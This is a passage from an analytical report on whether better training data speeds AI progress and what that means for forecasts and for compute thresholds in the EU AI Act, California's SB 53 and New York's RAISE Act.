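The best-known estimate of the gains, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is threefold a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 64 after an update to the data. Ho now guesses about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, counting all training, including the stages after pretraining. He says this guess might change from day to day.

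The intervals are wide because the data are poor. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and models reach the top scores on benchmarks too soon to show a long trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, a fivefold gain in a month is 5¹² a year, or about 240 million-fold. One of Ho's statistical models also assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

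### Whether the trend comes from data or from scale

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' architectures are.

Beren Millidge, whose argument Epoch AI summarises, thinks most of the improvement came from data. Developers moved from messy web text to heavily processed and often synthetic data, aimed at the tasks they wanted their models to do well. They also spend heavily on it. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over a billion dollars. The most striking gains come from training one model on the output of another. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute used to train the original.

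But the DistilBERT figure doesn't include training the teacher model. Such methods let developers copy an existing model's capability with little compute, but they help much less with reaching a new one. Ho also notes that some studies tried to exclude models trained this way and still found very fast progress.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues offer a rival explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They found that some innovations save more compute the larger the training run. On their account, a few old discoveries have kept producing gains because developers kept building larger models. In their tests, a modern transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was 6.3 times more efficient than the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, their results imply a total gain of over 20,000-fold, or 2.23-fold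 a year. Nearly all of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and from the Chinchilla study's better balance between model size and data.

That extrapolation extends five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment, and Gundlach and colleagues took the contribution of data from other studies instead of measuring it. Their account also doesn't easily explain why capabilities improved in the year before Ho's review, when training compute grew little. Ho thinks better data explains this more naturally, and he concludes that both factors matter. They may overlap, since better data could steepen the scaling curve.

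This dispute affects how much Morcos's claim should change forecasts. If Millidge is right, past data gains account for most of the trend that forecasters extrapolate, and future gains are needed just to sustain it. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the trend contains less data progress, so a large new gain from data would mostly add to the progress already forecast.

### An experiment that separates data from models

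A 2026 experiment measured the two contributions directly. The researchers took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using different combinations of recipe and dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model. Each training run used between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each compute budget, the researchers looked for the best balance between model size and number of tokens.

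Prediction errors on different datasets aren't comparable, so the researchers scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They then estimated how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match the older one's score. At the largest budget, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 (1.51 a year), and six years of better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7 (1.24 a year).

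Multiplying the two gains gives about 44-fold, but the measured joint gain from the 2019 recipe and dataset to the 2025 ones was about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The researchers report that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because adding their effects explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. That result applies to scores rather than compute and comes from a grid with one training run per combination, so it doesn't guarantee that the compute savings multiply.

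The gap makes it hard to say what share of progress came from data. If data is credited first, it accounts for a factor of 12 in the 15-fold gain, leaving a factor of 1.25 for the models. If the models are credited first, they account for a factor of 3.7, leaving about 4 for data. On a logarithmic scale, data's share ranges from about half to about nine-tenths, and is larger than the models' share in both cases.

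The experiment is also tiny by current standards. Training Grok 4 took about 50 million times more compute than the experiment's largest runs, and small models probably benefit more than large ones from careful data selection. Many advances in model design, such as methods that keep long training runs stable, exist to make large runs possible and show no benefit at this scale. The tests also favour training data that resembles them. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests are mainly questions in ordinary English.

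Other limits of the study suggest that data matters more than it found. It didn't cover synthetic data or material written by paid experts, and most of its datasets are selections from Common Crawl. The overall rate it found, 1.57-fold a year, is also far below the usual estimate of threefold, so it misses much of the progress, whether from data or from other sources.

### Counting a gain once

A forecaster who believes in another hundredfold gain might take an existing forecast of effective compute and multiply it by 100. That counts some of the gain twice, because the forecast already assumes that algorithmic progress continues, data included. One way to see the size of the problem is to convert the hundredfold gain into years of progress at different rates:

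| Assumed progress per year | Years needed for a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|
| 1.51 × (data only, in the 2026 experiment) | about 11 |
| 3 × (Ho and colleagues) | 4.2 |
| 10 × (Anson Ho's guess) | 2 |

If Ho's guess is right, a hundredfold gain amounts to two years of progress at the usual rate, but at the experiment's rate for data alone it would take more than a decade. The gain's effect on a forecast depends on when it arrives, and Morcos gave no date.

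Suppose that progress is threefold a year, of which data supplies a factor of 2 and everything else a factor of 1.5. This split is invented for illustration. The right correction is the new data gain divided by the data gain that the trend already assumed:

| Time taken by the 100-fold data gain | Data gain already in the trend | Correction to effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 8 × | 12.5 times more |
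| 6.6 years | 100 × | none |
| 10 years | 1,024 × | about 10 times less |

In the three-year case, with training compute also growing fivefold a year, the correction means that a given level of effective compute arrives about 11 months earlier. Multiplying by the full 100 would make it arrive 20 months earlier. The correction also depends on the assumed split. Over three years, it would be a factor of 58 if data had contributed a 1.2-fold gain a year, as a forecaster might suppose after reading Gundlach and colleagues, and a factor of 6.4 if data had contributed a 2.5-fold gain a year, which is closer to Millidge's view.

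Morcos's claim therefore justifies a shorter forecast only if data starts to improve faster than it has in the past and the improvement reaches the developers whose models the forecast covers. If a method gives a newcomer data as good as a frontier laboratory's private data, the newcomer reaches a given capability sooner, but the forecast for the frontier doesn't change. Data could improve faster because researchers can test many ideas about it by training small models and comparing the results, and AI systems could largely take over this work.

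If data keeps improving at the same pace as before, the claim explains the existing trend but gives no reason to forecast a different one. It still gives forecasters some reason to think the trend can continue.

The gains from data could run out, because developers can filter and rewrite a fixed stock of web pages only so many times. The forecast time would then be longer. In the invented example, losing those gains would cut algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year and growth in effective compute from 15-fold to 7.5-fold a year. A thousandfold increase in effective compute would take 3.4 years instead of about 2.6.

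## Cheaper training and legal thresholds set in compute

Laws in the European Union, California and New York single out powerful AI models by the compute used to train them. If better data lets a developer reach a given capability with a tenth of the compute, a model can fall below the legal thresholds and still be as capable as the models lawmakers had in mind. Morcos has made forecasts about the cost and size of future models but appears to have made no public statement about these laws, so any consequence for them is an inference from his claims about efficiency.

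### Three forecasts from August 2025

Morcos told Latent Space that a frontier model should cost most organisations a million dollars or less, at least in a specialised domain, and that the price would fall below a million "very, very soon". In his 2026 talk for AI Engineer, he estimated that a strong model for a narrow domain costs between high six figures and about $1 million. By his account, the forecast has roughly come true, but he named no model built for that price. His closest example is the legal model for Thomson Reuters, where further training on 100 billion tokens raised the score on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, by about five percentage points. The further training used less than 1 percent as many tokens as the pretraining of the open model it started from, and somebody else had paid for that pretraining.

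Rough arithmetic makes the figure plausible. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Assuming a training run achieves 40 percent of that and each chip costs $2 an hour, $1 million buys about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is enough to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, but it leaves nothing for salaries, data or failed runs. Morcos reported in 2026 that H100 prices had risen about 40 percent from their low at the end of 2025.

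His second forecast was that by about August 2028, most of the models that the vast majority of people use would have fewer than ten billion parameters. One of his reasons is the cost of running models. A company that spends $50 million a year running a model twice as large as it needs wastes $25 million in the first year, while training a smaller one might cost $2 million or $3 million. This argument is persuasive for a company with one narrow, heavily used application, but less so for general assistants, whose users ask about many subjects. The developers of the most popular assistants mostly keep their models' sizes secret, so outsiders may be unable to check the forecast even in 2028.

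Morcos also said he would bet against trillion-parameter models being the next frontier. Kimi K2, which came out a month earlier, already had a trillion parameters. A speaker on IBM's *Kimi K2, DeepSeek-R1 vibe check and Google's data center investments* called it the best open model, though not as good as the closed ones. If the bet is about total parameters, it was already doing badly among open models. But Morcos's argument was about the cost of running a model, which depends mainly on its active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. Kimi K2, like Trinity Large, uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the bet may still hold if it is about active parameters. Outsiders usually don't know the total or active parameter counts of the strongest closed models.

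### Why cheaper training need not reduce spending

On the same podcast, Morcos said that his customers want to train a $100 million model for $10 million. Nobody wants to train a $10 million model for $1 million, he said, because they already have the $10 million model. His customers use the efficiency gain to get a better model and may spend as much as before.

Whether total spending falls depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose better data makes effective compute ten times cheaper, and demand is proportional to price^−ε, where ε is the elasticity of demand. Spending is multiplied by 10^(ε−1), so it falls to about a third if ε is 0.5, stays the same if ε is 1, and roughly triples if ε is 1.5.

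Recent history suggests, but doesn't prove, that demand is elastic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. By most estimates, training became several times more efficient each year over the same period, yet spending still rose. But investment, revenue and competition also pushed spending up, and Anthropic's figure covers more than training.

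In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of greater compute efficiency. The access effect lets more developers reach a given capability, and the performance effect lets each developer get more out of its compute. Developers with the most compute therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and others follow as the cost of training falls. They conclude that the largest developers have a particular duty to test their models for new risks and share what they find, and that governments should prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available.

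In Morcos's example, a customer gets a $100 million model for $10 million. At the assumed chip prices, that cuts training compute from about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 7 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, with no loss of capability. A developer who still spends $100 million stays above the threshold and gets a better model.

If frontier laboratories already have data as good as DatologyAI's, selling curation to everyone else mainly produces the access effect, in which more developers can train a model of a given capability. Anson Ho warned in Epoch AI's newsletter that if others can easily copy efficiency gains, then soon after frontier models can help novices develop biological weapons, the novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves.

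### The thresholds and their legal effect

| Law | Training compute | Legal effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (guidelines) | 10²³ FLOP | Indicates a general-purpose model | Applies, but the figure is not binding |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, and so of systemic risk | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Defines a frontier model | In force |
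| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Defines a frontier model | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The lower EU figure applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model above that figure may fall outside the rules if it lacks generality, and a model below it may be covered. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open models can be exempt from some documentation duties, but only if they don't pose systemic risk.

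The provider of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can try to persuade the Commission that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in 2026, but the National Law Review notes that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

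The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning towards its compute threshold. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and only they face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

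New York's legislature rewrote the RAISE Act in 2026 to resemble California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same compute and revenue figures as California's, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the earlier version defined large developers by compute. Better data can reduce a developer's compute more easily than its revenue, but revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do. No federal threshold is in force. President Biden's 2023 executive order set one at 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

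### Whether the compute behind better data counts

Rephrasing uses compute before training begins. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) count this compute towards the 10²⁵ threshold if the synthetic data is not public. This includes compute spent on discarded text, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count the compute for all 100. Only compute that directly updates the model's parameters counts towards the 10²³ figure.

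The EU guidelines count some of the compute needed to apply a data recipe, but they leave out other compute that helps make a model efficient. Developers need not count compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, to train a teacher model whose outputs they use, or to run exploratory experiments that lead to better techniques. Morcos says DatologyAI has run hundreds of thousands of experiments, and none of that compute would count towards a customer's total.

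SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. It refers to compute used for the training run and later modifications, so a developer could argue that compute used to rephrase data doesn't count toward the threshold.

### AFM-4.5B and Trinity Large

Training AFM-4.5B took about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP (6 × 4.5 billion parameters × 7 trillion tokens). By the same formula, training Trinity Large, with 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens, took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

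AFM-4.5B's training compute is therefore about twice the EU's lower figure and 1/53 of the systemic-risk threshold. Trinity Large would need 7.5 times as much compute to reach the systemic-risk threshold and 75 times as much to reach the American thresholds. Using all 400 billion of its parameters in the formula would give 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly put it above the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data would probably still leave Trinity Large well below 10²⁵ FLOP. DatologyAI's dataset for Arcee contains roughly 8 trillion synthetic tokens. If a model with 3 billion parameters generated them, at two operations per parameter per token, that would add about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or 4 percent. A model with 70 billion parameters would add 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and bring the total to about 2.4 × 10²⁴. Reading the source documents and generating text that was later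 discarded would add more, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

Morcos says Arcee spent less than $20 million on the whole programme, including salaries, research, repeated runs and several models. At the assumed chip prices, the final run for Trinity Large would cost about $1.8 million, though it could cost more because models of this type often use chips less efficiently. Compute thresholds therefore cover only a small part of the resources needed to build the model.

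There is less evidence on capability. Morcos said that Trinity Large matched the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi on many tasks and beat Claude on a couple, but he didn't specify the tests or all the versions. The model's developer is also his company's customer, so his account isn't independent. Latent Space's host judged AFM-4.5B roughly level with Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma and a little worse than Qwen3. That comparison gives no reason for a threshold aimed at the most capable models to cover AFM-4.5B.

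Trinity Large is a closer case. The EU's threshold dates from 2023. If training has since become three times more efficient each year, less than two years of progress would make up the factor of 7.5, and Trinity Large could match a 2023 model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. At the 1.57-fold yearly rate from the experiment with small models, closing the gap would take about four and a half years.

### Thresholds as a first filter

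Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds as governments have designed them are shortsighted and likely to fail. She considers the relationship between compute and risk uncertain and quickly changing, partly because better data can make up for less compute, as Morcos also claims.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter to select models for closer examination. They favor compute because it correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can verify it. They accept that it is an imperfect proxy for risk and say it should not by itself decide what safety measures a developer must take.

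Morcos's claim weakens the correlation but leaves the practical advantages intact. If the largest developers reinvest their savings, the first model with a new dangerous capability will probably still exceed the threshold. The threshold will miss later models that reach the same capability with less compute. Thresholds are therefore better for early warning of a capability than for controlling its spread. California's legislature anticipated this problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require another law.

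One remedy is to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. To keep covering the capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, it would have to fall like this:

| Efficiency gain per year | Threshold after three years | Which of the two models it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 × (the 2026 experiment) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Neither |
| 3 × (Ho and colleagues) | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | Trinity Large |
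| 10 × (Anson Ho's guess) | 10²² FLOP | Both |

At the fastest rate, the systemic-risk threshold would drop below the amount of compute that now indicates a model is general-purpose. Many small developers would then have to do safety work meant for frontier models.

The pressure to update the EU's threshold comes from the opposite problem. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had called for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. As of 27 July 2026, the Act still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). It requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements as one reason to do so.

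Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a threshold meant to identify such models must rise as the largest training runs grow. A threshold meant to catch a fixed dangerous capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, must fall as training becomes more efficient, so a single number cannot serve both purposes for long.

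Regulators could instead multiply a model's compute by an efficiency factor, but the factor would be hard to choose. Purely as an illustration, applying DatologyAI's 2024 multiplier against RedPajama (7.7) to Trinity Large gives 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU threshold. Using its multiplier against DCLM (3.4) gives 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold. Developers would also have a reason to advertise a large multiplier to customers and report a small one to regulators, who couldn't check it without access to secret data recipes.

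Capability tests avoid this difficulty because they measure what a model can do, however its developer trained it. But developers can run them only after at least some training, and testing every small model for dangerous capabilities would be expensive. Benchmark scores can also mislead when the training data resembles the tests. In DatologyAI's vision experiments, for example, gains were larger on familiar formats.

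The most workable option is to keep a compute threshold as the automatic trigger and test selected models below it. The EU already has the legal power to do this, because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its training compute. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the quality or size of the dataset among the factors the Commission must consider. A regulator convinced by Morcos's claims could therefore start by testing models that combine moderate compute with unusually good data.

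SB 53 gives California's officials no comparable power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model, but the legislature would have to make the change. The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify whether it does. Raw compute meets both criteria better than an efficiency-adjusted figure or a capability test.
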